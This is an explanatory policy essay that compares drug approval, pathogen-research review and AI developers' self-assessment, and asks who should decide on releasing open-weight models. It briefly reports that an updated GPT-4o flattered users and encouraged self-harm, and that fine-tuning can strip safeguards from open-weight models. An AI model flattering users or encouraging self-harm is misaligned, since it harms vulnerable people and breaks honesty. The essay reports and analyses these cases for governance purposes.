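# Who should weigh the benefits and risks of releasing an AI model: independent regulators or the developers themselves

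## Who weighs benefit against risk in drugs, laboratory research and AI

Benefit-risk assessment means judging whether the good that a product or activity is likely to do outweighs the harm. Medicine has the most developed form of it. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency for medicines, finds it safe and effective. Because every drug can have side effects, the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guidance document for drug companies, treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks when people use it as the label directs.

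Biologists who want federal money to alter a dangerous virus also need a review of benefits and risks before they start. AI developers mostly review their own products and then decide whether to release them. Some critics want an independent body to take over part or all of that judgement. The disagreement matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because a developer cannot take a model back after publishing it.

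### The four jobs

Weighing benefit against risk involves four jobs. Someone produces the evidence, for instance by running a clinical trial or testing how much a model helps with a cyberattack. Someone checks whether that evidence is sound and complete. Someone decides whether the product goes ahead. Someone answers for the decision if it turns out badly, whether by paying compensation, losing funds or explaining themselves in public. One party can do all four, or several can share them.

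The table shows who does each job in the United States. A closed model is one that the developer keeps on its servers and lets customers use remotely.

| Job | New drug | Federally funded pathogen experiment | Closed AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the evidence | The company that develops the drug | The scientist, with a committee at the scientist's institution | The developer | The developer; after release, anyone who downloads the model |
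| Checking it | FDA staff | A single review body of officials and experts | The developer's staff, sometimes outside testers, and government officials if the developer volunteers the model | The developer's staff and sometimes outside testers; the place of these models in government review is unclear |
| Deciding | The FDA | The agency that would pay for the work | The developer | The developer |
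| Answering for mistakes | The company, in court and through lost sales; the FDA, before Congress | The scientist and institution, which can lose federal funding for up to five years | The developer | The developer in principle, but also whoever modified or ran the copy that did harm |

Drugs are subject to approval regulation, which means a product may not be sold or released until an agency has examined test evidence and approved it. The company that develops the drug, called its sponsor, pays for the trials and submits the results. Besides approving or refusing a drug, the FDA can approve it only for patients in whom the benefits clearly exceed the risks, put a boxed warning on the label, or require more studies once the drug is on sale. It compares the drug with existing treatments and may accept more risk where there are none. Doctors and patients then weigh the benefits and risks themselves.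 They may turn down a drug the FDA has approved, but they generally cannot buy one it has refused, even if they would gladly take the risk. For some products, the FDA also considers harm to people other than the patient, such as harm from misuse of opioid painkillers or accidental exposure to them.

The pathogen column concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an infectious agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. They usually do this to predict how a virus will evolve or to design vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding the most dangerous work.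 Work that might turn out to be dangerous goes through the steps in the table, and the funding agency makes the final decision. Institutions have until January 2027 to form their committees. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, affected projects were to stay paused until the agency had written its own requirements, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

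Both AI columns describe self-assessment, in which the developer tests the model, judges the results and decides on release. The federal government offers a voluntary review before release. Developers may hand over a model for up to 30 days, Fortune (2026) reported in August. It is uncertain which models qualify, because the White House had not published the rules by mid-October. The version that officials showed to companies on 4 August covered only closed models, according to people who spoke to the news outlet Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* (2026) described reported plans to include powerful open-weight models as well. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (2026) still listed the coverage of the rules as unresolved.

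When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, the drug stays off the whole American market, but an AI developer's decision that a model is too dangerous to publish binds only that developer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that another company can freely publish a model of the same kind after minimal testing.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

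A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting those numbers until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model, but they may not be able to rebuild it from scratch, because developers that publish weights often withhold the training data and much of the code. Özcan and colleagues therefore prefer the term "open-weight" to "open-source".

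The developer of a closed model keeps control of the weights and runs the model on servers it controls. Users send requests through a website or app, and programs send them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software call on another. Because all requests and answers pass through those servers, the developer can check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, close accounts and replace the model overnight.

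In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights on a public site such as Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, and users run their own copies on machines they own or rent. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, required at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total. Renting is often easier than buying, and the smallest versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 can run on a personal computer. The cost of hardware keeps casual users away from the largest models but does little to stop a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group.

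People have good reasons to want their own copy of a model. Sensitive data can stay on their machines, the version they use never changes without warning, and they can adapt the model freely. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek-R1 also let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the most advanced of its time. But when a model runs on users' own machines, its developer can neither see what they do with it nor keep its safeguards in place. Users can easily switch off filters that sit outside the model. They can also remove safeguards trained into the model itself, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with weapons, by fine-tuning it (training it further on a comparatively small set of new examples). Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models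 that users have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They believe that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so protective techniques can only make removing safeguards more laborious.

Two releases by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, show how publishing a model's weights limits what a developer can do about faults found later. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which by early 2026 had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If testers had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone stop using the old one.

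A drug company can withdraw a drug by ceasing to make and ship it, while pharmacies return or destroy their stock. Withdrawal does nothing for patients already harmed, but new injuries tail off as the remaining tablets run out, because patients can't make more. A model's weights, however, can be copied perfectly at almost no cost. The developer can delete its own files and ask hosting sites to do the same, which makes the model harder to find, but copies on private machines still work and their owners can share them. Licence terms are a weak substitute for recall. Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

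Pathogen research shares part of this problem, because a laboratory can halt an experiment but cannot recall an escaped virus or a published method. This helps explain why review comes before the work begins.

Publishing a model's weights too early is a more permanent mistake than withholding them too long, because the developer cannot take them back. A developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later if the worries prove unfounded, although people who would have used the model go without it in the meantime. Casper and colleagues suggest staged deployment, in which the developer first gives partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and only then decides whether to publish the weights. This keeps the decision reversible for longer but slows the release.

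### Terms used in the dispute

The burden of proof is the duty to produce convincing evidence, and whoever carries it loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The FDA rejects a drug if trials leave it unclear whether the drug works, because a 1962 law put the burden on the manufacturer. A developer that assesses its own release has no such duty unless it imposes one on itself, and in practice the burden tends to fall on whoever objects.

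A conflict of interest exists when the party making a judgement gains from one answer, whether or not that answer is right. An AI developer has one when it decides whether worrying test results should delay a model that it expects to win customers. The term does not imply dishonesty. Public bodies can have conflicts of interest too, such as an agency that reviews the risks of research it wants done.

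The information gap is the difference between what the developer knows about its product and what a reviewer can find out. When Meta released an advanced series of open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, outsiders could not tell how well the models met it. The information gap is a reason to leave the judgement with the developer, who usually knows the model best, even though conflicts of interest are a reason to move it elsewhere. Much of the argument about who should decide is over which of these problems is worse, and whether a reviewer with enough access could close the gap.

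Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and other means. A new model that explains how to write a computer virus adds little if older models, already on thousands of hard drives, explain it equally well. The FDA makes a similar comparison between a new drug and existing treatments. In AI, the point of comparison changes quickly. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. An ability new to open models may therefore already exist in a closed model with filters and monitoring. People disagree about how much the loss of those controls should count.

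A false approval allows a product whose harms exceed its benefits, such as a sleeping pill that causes more fatal accidents than better sleep can justify. A false refusal blocks one whose benefits exceed its harms. CIDRAP reported that ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, fears this second kind of mistake in the new pathogen policy, which it expects to hinder the country's response to future outbreaks.

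### The question

The same party need not do all four jobs involved in weighing the benefits and risks of releasing an AI model. Outside review means any check of the developer's evidence or decision by a body the developer does not control, with or without the power to refuse release. A government office could examine a developer's tests and leave the decision to the developer, or it could hold a veto while relying on tests the developer ran, as the FDA does with drugs. A third-party assessor, a private body separate from both the developer and the state, could do the checking instead. Or developers could keep the first three jobs while courts make them pay for the harm their models cause.

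Who should decide whether to release an AI model is a separate question from how dangerous AI models are and whether open weights do more good than harm. People who agree about a model's risks can still disagree about whose estimate should settle its release, and someone who favours publishing the weights may still want an independent body to confirm that this is safe.

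## How the decider's incentives change the decision

Two parties can agree on what the evidence about an AI model means and still disagree about releasing it, because they stand to gain and lose different things. Economists have studied this problem mostly in drug regulation and accident law. Their models help show when a developer's own judgement is good enough and which kinds of outside review would improve on it.

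### Private and social payoffs

Suppose releasing a model would bring benefits worth 100 and cause an expected harm of 150 (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). Society would have a net loss of 50. But if the developer captures 20% of the benefit, mainly as revenue, and bears only 2% of the harm, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, it would gain 20 and lose 3, for a net gain of 17.

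An agency can err in the other direction. Releasing a model with a benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 40 would leave society 60 better off. But if the agency gets credit for 20% of the benefit and blame for all of the harm, it gains 20 and loses 40 by approving the model, so it refuses. This imbalance is plausible because people hurt by an approved product can point to the agency that approved it, while people who would have been helped by a refused product may never hear of it.

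More generally, if a release has benefit B and expected harm H, society gains when B is larger than H. A decider who receives a share *a* of the benefit and bears a share *b* of the harm gains when *a*B is larger than *b*H, or equivalently when H/B is smaller than *a*/*b*. The developer above has an *a*/*b* of 10, so it would release a model even if the expected harm were nine times the benefit. The agency has an *a*/*b* of 0.2, so it would refuse any model whose expected harm exceeds a fifth of the benefit.

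The two shares can be small as long as they are equal. If the developer bore 20% of the harm instead of 2%, it would lose 30 against a gain of 20 and would hold the model back. If the agency took blame for only 20% of the harm, it would lose 8 against a gain of 20 and would approve the release. All these figures are illustrative and leave out motives such as conscience and professional pride. They also assume that the decider knows B and H, but nobody knows these very precisely for a new AI model.

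### When the developer should decide and pay for the harm

Liability is one way to make the developer bear more of the harm. The developer decides for itself whether to release the model, and courts make it compensate the people it hurts. Under the alternative, safety regulation, a public authority sets rules or grants permission beforehand. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) found that which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

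Liability works best when the private party knows more than the authority about the benefits and risks of its activity and the price of precautions. A party that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will use that knowledge well, without having to explain it to an official. For this to work, the party must have enough money to cover the harm and must expect its victims to sue. Liability is also often cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while regulators also spend time on the many products that would never have hurt anyone.

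Liability is also attractive when risks are hard to estimate. As Shavell (2011) notes in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, the state can make injurers pay for the harm that occurs without working out the expected harm in advance.

This reasoning fails when the harm is larger than the injurer's assets. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's expected loss is only $10 million, because it can't lose more than it owns. A precaution that removed the risk for $30 million a year would be worth paying for from society's point of view, but not from the company's. The company's expected loss would stay the same even if the possible damage rose to $100 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is one of the main topics of Shavell's encyclopaedia entry *liability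 for accidents* (2008).

The chance of escaping a lawsuit weakens incentives in a similar way, but courts can partly correct for it by raising damages. If only half of all victims sue, doubling the damages restores the incentive. Raising damages adds no incentive when the original amount would already take everything the company has. Compulsory insurance helps up to the limit of the policy if insurers can judge the risk well enough to charge careless companies more.

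For AI, some of Shavell's considerations favour liability and others favour regulation. The developer usually knows its model better than any official, which favours liability. A very large company could also pay for most accidents, though a start-up or a university laboratory could not, and a catastrophe might exceed the assets of any of them. Lawsuits are particularly difficult when a model's weights are open. A victim may be unable to find the person who misused a downloaded copy, and a court may then have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to a developer whose safeguards that person removed.

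In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that it is generally better to use both systems than either alone. Regulation falls short because the regulator lacks full information, and liability falls short because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. A regulator could, for example, set a minimum safety standard for every developer, while the threat of damages gives developers with unusually risky models a reason to do more. The case for leaving the decision to developers would be stronger if they had to show that they could pay for the worst plausible accident. If regulators could see everything the developers see, there would be less reason to leave it to developers.

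Liability can also stop releases that society would want. The developer in the first example captures 20% of the benefit, so if courts made it pay for all of the harm, it would withhold the model that is worth 60 to society, just like the overcautious agency. This risk is greatest when most of the benefit goes to other people, as it may when a developer gives its weights away. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) compared liability with advance authorisation and with later withdrawal from the market. They concluded that the law should shield activities from liability when the benefits to outsiders are large, and use liability to discourage excessive experimentation when those benefits are small.

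Henry and colleagues analyse two phases. A company experiments before it introduces a product, and everyone goes on learning once the product is in use. If enough bad news arrives, the product comes off the market. They find that authorisation, where a government uses it, should be lenient. Applying that advice to open weights is risky because nobody can withdraw them. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a closer case, in which the important information emerges only after an activity has begun and undoing the activity is costly, although a release of open weights effectively cannot be undone at all.

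### Many developers, one release

When several developers can each release a similar model, a harmful one may come out even if all of them want only what is best for society. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The developer most optimistic about the release in effect makes the decision, and when there are many developers, the most optimistic one is likely to be too optimistic.

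One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose a release would be harmful, and each of N developers independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − *p*)^N, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. If *p* is 0.16, the chance of a release is 16% with one developer, about 50% with four, and about 82% with ten.

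A value of 0.16 for *p* can be derived from a model by Bostrom and colleagues, in which each party's estimate equals the true value plus a random error that follows a bell curve. If the release is harmful by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical error), about 16% of estimates will be above zero, making the release wrongly appear beneficial.

Because of the curse, having many independent developers protects the public very poorly against false approvals, but it protects very well against false refusals. If the release were beneficial by the same amount, and each of ten developers had a 16% chance of wrongly holding back, the public would miss out only if all ten did so, which would happen about once in 90 million cases.

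Bostrom and colleagues do not assume that people are selfish or generally optimistic, but either trait makes the problem worse. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, also considers people who are too pessimistic on average. Pessimism makes each person less likely to go ahead, but the chance that somebody does still rises as the group grows.

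The most obvious remedy is to share evidence. If ten developers pooled their estimates and all followed the average, most of their independent errors would cancel out. But their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a flawed benchmark can mislead everyone who uses it. The table uses the same bell curve for ten developers considering a release that is harmful by one standard deviation, with three levels of correlation between their errors.

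| Correlation between any two developers' errors | Chance of release if each decides alone | Chance of release if all follow the average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 82% | Less than 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 9% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 16% | 16% |

The unilateralist's curse is weaker when developers make the same mistakes, because they then behave more like a single developer. But shared mistakes also remove most of the benefit of comparing assessments. If ten developers rely on the same faulty test, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one developer's opinion. An outside reviewer adds most when it makes different mistakes from the developers, for instance because it designs its own tests.

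Developers that cannot share evidence, perhaps because it is a trade secret or itself dangerous, could instead release a model only if its estimated benefit exceeds a safety margin. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best margin for a case in which the true values of possible projects vary as much as the errors in judging them. Two parties should each go ahead only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and four parties only if it exceeds one standard deviation. A majority vote also works well. With five developers and a *p* of 0.16, the chance of a harmful release is 58% if each acts alone and about 3% if all follow a majority vote, provided that their errors are independent. It is less clear who should vote. A vote among the companies able to release such a model leaves out companies that never built one because they judged the technology too dangerous, as well as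 everyone else the release would affect.

Giving the decision to one body also removes the unilateralist's curse, even if that body is no wiser than the average developer. This argument for a regulator does not depend on developers being greedy or regulators being clever. But if each country has its own regulator, the most permissive country decides, because people everywhere can download weights published there.

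Giving several reviewers a veto can create the reverse problem, in which they block a beneficial release. If ten bodies each had an independent 16% chance of wrongly vetoing such a release, at least one would block it about 82% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Adding reviewers with vetoes therefore makes review more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate.

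*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects to using the idea to discourage people from acting on their own. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong, but they suggest that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also accept that the curse may have been useful when scholars deferred too much to authority. Whether it is useful in AI depends on whether developers today lean towards caution or release, and competition between them suggests they lean towards release.

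The danger also depends on how many developers can build the model and on what is already public. Later releases add less risk, so the curse matters most for the first open release of a new ability.

### How evidence standards discipline an applicant

An agency that relies on applicants' own tests can still influence which products they submit. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how, using drug trials as its main example. A worthless drug can pass a trial by luck, and the probability that it does is the false-positive rate. A company that knows its drug is worthless may still find the gamble attractive.

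Suppose a trial costs $10 million and passes a worthless drug 5% of the time. If approval would bring a profit of $100 million, a company with a worthless drug can expect 5% of that, or $5 million. It would lose $5 million on average, so it does not run the trial. If approval would bring $1 billion, the company can expect $50 million and would make $40 million on average. Whether the same statistical standard discourages companies from testing worthless drugs therefore depends on how much they would profit from approval.

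The consequences for patients can be serious. If there are 20 worthless drugs for every effective one, companies test them all, and the trial passes 80% of the effective drugs, then one worthless drug passes on average for every 0.8 effective ones. This means 56% of approved drugs do not work. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.5% would make testing worthless drugs unprofitable even with $1 billion at stake. Worthless drugs would then disappear from the approved list, mostly because companies would stop submitting them.

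A sponsor with a worthless drug gains on average from a trial when the false-positive rate multiplied by the profit exceeds the cost of the trial. The break-even rate is the cost divided by the profit, or 5% for a $50 million trial and a $1 billion profit. Bates and colleagues apply this to three simplified versions of FDA practice, again with trials that cost $50 million in total. The table gives the sponsor's average gain or loss, in millions of dollars, from testing a drug it knows is worthless.

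| Standard of evidence | Chance that a worthless drug passes | Profit of $1 billion | Profit of $10 billion | Profit of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both positive | 0.0625% | −49 | −44 | +13 |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −45 | 0 | +450 |
| Two trials, at least one positive | 4.94% | −1 | +444 | about +4,900 |

The usual requirement of two positive trials deters bluffing except for the most lucrative drugs. The loosest standard barely deters bluffing for an ordinary drug. Bates and colleagues say the loosest standard is looser than typical FDA behaviour, although the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

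A stricter standard is not always better. If the profit from a drug is only five times the cost of the trial, a false-positive rate of up to 20% would still deter companies from testing drugs they believe are ineffective. A 5% limit would keep out more effective drugs without improving deterrence. Some analysts have proposed thresholds between 1% and 30%, depending on the type of drug. Bates and colleagues object that this proposal ignores how a looser threshold would change which drugs companies submit.

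Bates and colleagues propose tying the reward to the strength of the evidence. The regulator would let a company choose in advance how its maximum profit will depend on the trial result, as long as the average permitted profit would not exceed the cost of the trial if the drug were worthless. The limit equals the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value, a statistical score that averages at most 1 when the drug does not work and can grow very large when it does. A company that knows its drug is worthless therefore cannot expect to earn more than the trial costs. Bates and colleagues prove that such contracts give the best worst-case result for a regulator who does not know how many applicants are knowingly submitting worthless drugs. The proposal would be a large change for the FDA, which does not cap prices or profits.

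Their result depends on the company knowing whether its drug works. Companies are usually unsure, and a hopeful company may run a trial that a company bluffing about a drug it knows is ineffective would avoid. Bates and colleagues therefore treat the break-even rate as the minimum standard a regulator should require. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes related work in which the applicant is uncertain and the regulator subsidises part of its research. Companies may also dislike risk, which *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) examines. Caution makes bluffing less attractive, but it can also deter companies with good drugs. Bates and colleagues leave out lawsuits, sceptical insurers and reputational damage, which also discourage bluffing. If any of these deterrents were strong enough, the regulator could use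 a looser standard.

The same arithmetic would apply to a safety test that AI developers had to pass before release. If the test cost $1 million and the release would earn $1 billion, a developer with a dangerous model would gain on average from taking the test if it wrongly passed such models more than 0.1% of the time. Cheap tests must therefore be harder to pass by chance than expensive ones. They are also easier to repeat. If a test wrongly passed dangerous models 5% of the time, a developer that could run it 14 times in private and report only the best result would have about an even chance of passing a dangerous model.

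### Who should control when testing stops

Besides setting the standard, someone must decide when there is enough evidence. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this as a game between an applicant and an evaluator. The applicant pays for research and profits from approval whether or not the product is good, while the evaluator gains from approval only if the product is good. Both see every result as it arrives and update their estimate of the probability that the product is good.

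Suppose an evaluator gains 100 from approving a good product and loses 150 from approving a bad one. The evaluator breaks even when the product has a 60% chance of being good, because 60% of 100 equals 40% of 150. If the applicant controls the research and may ask for approval only once, it stops researching as soon as the estimated chance reaches 60%, because more research could only endanger an approval it can already get.

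This arrangement serves the evaluator badly when research is free and delay does no harm. Suppose 30 of 100 products are good, and the applicants test each one until the estimated chance that it is good reaches 60% or falls to zero. On average, all 30 good products and 20 bad ones reach 60%. The evaluator approves them and gains nothing overall, because the gain of 100 from each good product is offset by the loss of 150 from each bad one. If the evaluator could instead announce a standard close to certainty before the research began, the applicants would keep testing, and only the 30 good products would pass.

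When research is costly, an applicant gives up if success looks too distant to justify the expense, and a higher standard for approval makes it give up sooner. Some good products then fail because their early results were unlucky. The evaluator has little reason to avoid setting a high standard, since it does not pay for the research or share the applicant's profit. People also lose out while they wait for good products. Henry and Ottaviani prove that if research is costly enough or delay matters enough, society does better when the applicant controls when research stops.

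Under applicant control, the evaluator can still refuse approval and loses only the power to demand more research. The result therefore does not directly support self-assessment, in which the developer also makes the final decision. Henry and Ottaviani also find that both the evaluator and the applicant do worse when the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence than when it announces a standard and keeps to it. An AI reviewer with an open-ended right to request further tests would be in the same position, and could help both itself and the developer by publishing in advance what the developer must show.

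Henry and Ottaviani's case for applicant control depends on the applicant being unable to hide or misreport results. If the applicant could do so, the evaluator might approve products that it would have refused on the full record. The conclusion would also reverse if research were cheap and quick, or if the product's price were low enough. Applicant control limits the damage when a high price makes the evaluator, who pays it, more reluctant to approve, so it helps less when the price is low. A public agency that takes the cost of research into account may want a stricter standard than usual for very profitable products, to discourage companies from running expensive trials of unpromising ones.

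The decision also depends heavily on whose losses the evaluator counts. In the basic version of the game, the evaluator represents patients, who take the drug and suffer if it is bad. But an AI model could harm many people who never use it. A fraudster who downloads an open-weight model benefits from it, so only an evaluator that also answers to the fraudster's victims has a reason to refuse its release.

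## How the 1962 drug law put the burden of proof on the manufacturer

American drug companies once assessed their own products, much as AI developers do now. Until 1938, no federal law required a company to test a medicine before selling it, and officials who wanted a medicine off the market had to prove their case in court. In 1938 Congress gave the FDA a chance to object before a drug went on sale, and in 1962 it required the company to prove that the drug worked and wait for the agency's approval.

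### From self-assessment to a right to object

Banbar, a supposed diabetes cure made of milk sugar and a plant called horsetail, shows how heavy the government's burden of proof was. Some diabetics took it instead of insulin. The law at the time forbade false claims of a cure only if the seller intended to defraud people. When the FDA seized Banbar in the mid-1930s, the seller offered customers' thank-you letters as evidence of his good faith. Officials matched some of the letters with the writers' death certificates, which gave diabetes as the cause. According to the historian Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, the seller still won because the court found that he had not meant to cheat anyone.

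In 1937, another company dissolved sulfanilamide, a useful drug against infections, in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It checked the product's taste and colour but not its safety, and more than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. The FDA had 60 days to object and could extend this to 180. If it did not object in time, the application took effect automatically and the company could start selling the drug.

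The FDA could therefore let a drug go on sale by doing nothing, but to refuse one it had to give notice and offer the company a hearing. If the agency received 100 applications and could examine only 80 before the deadlines, the other 20 drugs would go on sale unexamined. Companies also did not have to show that their drugs worked, although the FDA kept out some worthless treatments for cancer and diabetes by classing them as unsafe.

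### How Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide

In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe and that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had joined the agency about a month earlier. It was the second application she reviewed. In her autobiography, quoted in WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she recalled that her supervisors expected no trouble from a sleeping pill.

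Kelsey thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research, and she wanted data on the effects of long-term use. The drug would have gone on sale if she had not responded within 60 days, so she returned the application as incomplete before the deadline. She kept asking for more evidence, and her requests restarted the 60-day period several times, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). A Merrell executive pressed her with phone calls, letters and visits, which UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* describes as aggressive even by the standards of the day. The company also went to her superior, who supported her.

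Early in 1961, Kelsey learned from a British medical journal that some people taking thalidomide had developed nerve damage in their hands and feet. She asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, partly because she had spent time during the Second World War studying how drugs cross the placenta. Nobody connected thalidomide with birth defects until late that year, when two doctors, one in Germany and one in Australia, did so independently. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. The FDA historian John Swann, interviewed for the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, put the worldwide toll at 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects, plus an unknown number of stillbirths.

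Kelsey only had to keep pointing out that Merrell had not shown thalidomide to be safe, without having to discover that it harmed unborn children. The 1938 act let the FDA refuse a drug if the company's safety tests were inadequate, as well as if the drug was shown to be unsafe, so the burden of proof on safety already lay partly with the manufacturer. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes the law differently, as letting her refuse the drug only if she proved it unsafe. The law's weak point was the automatic deadline, because a less persistent reviewer could have let the drug through by doing nothing.

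Kelsey's review also failed to protect everyone. The 1938 act let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for research. The FDA believed a few dozen doctors were testing thalidomide, but Merrell had sent it to more than 1,000, who gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. Many patients did not know the drug was experimental. Swann counts about 17 American babies with thalidomide injuries and attributes about ten cases to the supposed research and the rest to pills that parents had brought from abroad.

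### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because of high prices. Companies defended their prices by citing the cost of research, which drew attention to how poor much of that research was. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief lawyer, later recalled that company doctors gave samples to local physicians and submitted the friendly letters they got back as scientific evidence. The industry and the American Medical Association opposed Kefauver's bill, which struggled until the thalidomide story reached the front pages in July 1962. Both houses passed the bill unanimously that October.

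Thalidomide was a safety disaster, and the existing safety review had kept it off the American market, but the new law's biggest requirement, somewhat oddly, concerned effectiveness. The table compares the two laws.

| | 1938 act | After the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| If the FDA stays silent | The application takes effect after 60 days, or up to 180 if the FDA extends the period | The drug stays off the market, although the FDA is supposed to decide within 180 days |
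| What the company must show | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| Testing in people | Few federal controls | The company notifies the FDA before trials begin, and participants must give informed consent |
| After approval | The FDA can suspend a drug if new evidence shows it to be unsafe | The company must report serious side effects, and the FDA can also withdraw a drug that lacks evidence of effectiveness |

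Informed consent means that people agree to take part after learning, among other things, that the drug is experimental.

The 1962 law required what Clarke, in *50 Years Ago*, calls an affirmative decision, so silence from the FDA now meant refusal instead of consent. If the agency could examine only 80 of 100 applications on time, the other 20 drugs would wait instead of going on sale. An overworked agency would therefore delay good drugs instead of letting bad ones through.

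Congress required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness and defined it as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The investigations must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will have the effect claimed on its label. A controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who take something else, such as a placebo (a dummy pill).

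A drug can meet the definition even if most experts are unconvinced, provided that others can fairly conclude from good trials that it works. A Senate committee considered requiring a "preponderance" of evidence, which would have excluded any claim that most experts doubted. It chose the milder word "substantial" because it expected responsible experts to disagree often about drugs, as Judge Russell (1972) explains in *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson*. A drug also does not have to work better than existing ones.

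Congress was much stricter about the kind of evidence. A company needed controlled trials, no matter how many doctors believed in its drug. Junod attributes the law's strength to this requirement, a last-minute compromise that left experts to decide later what counted as an adequate and well-controlled study.

### Applying the new burden to drugs already on sale

The FDA also had to apply the new standard to drugs it had cleared for safety alone. Between 1938 and 1962 it had let 9,457 applications take effect, and about 4,000 of the drugs they covered were still on sale. Companies were selling thousands of close copies that had no applications of their own. Congress gave manufacturers two years to gather evidence of effectiveness.

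In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences, a private scientific body that advises the government, to carry out the Drug Efficacy Study. Thirty panels of experts examined evidence from manufacturers, the FDA and published research, and drew on their own experience. They rated each claim made for a drug separately, with grades such as "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective" and "ineffective".

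The panels evaluated about 16,500 claims for the 4,000 drugs. They found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness and that only 434 drugs, or about 11%, were effective for every use the manufacturer claimed. These figures come from the Supreme Court's 1973 opinion in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott and Dunning*.

The study is strong evidence that companies free to judge the effectiveness of their own products had made thousands of claims they could not support. It does not show that 89% of the drugs were useless, because manufacturers made about four claims per drug on average, and a single unsupported claim kept a drug off the list of 434. Some unsupported claims may also have been true, since companies had often never run the trials that could confirm them.

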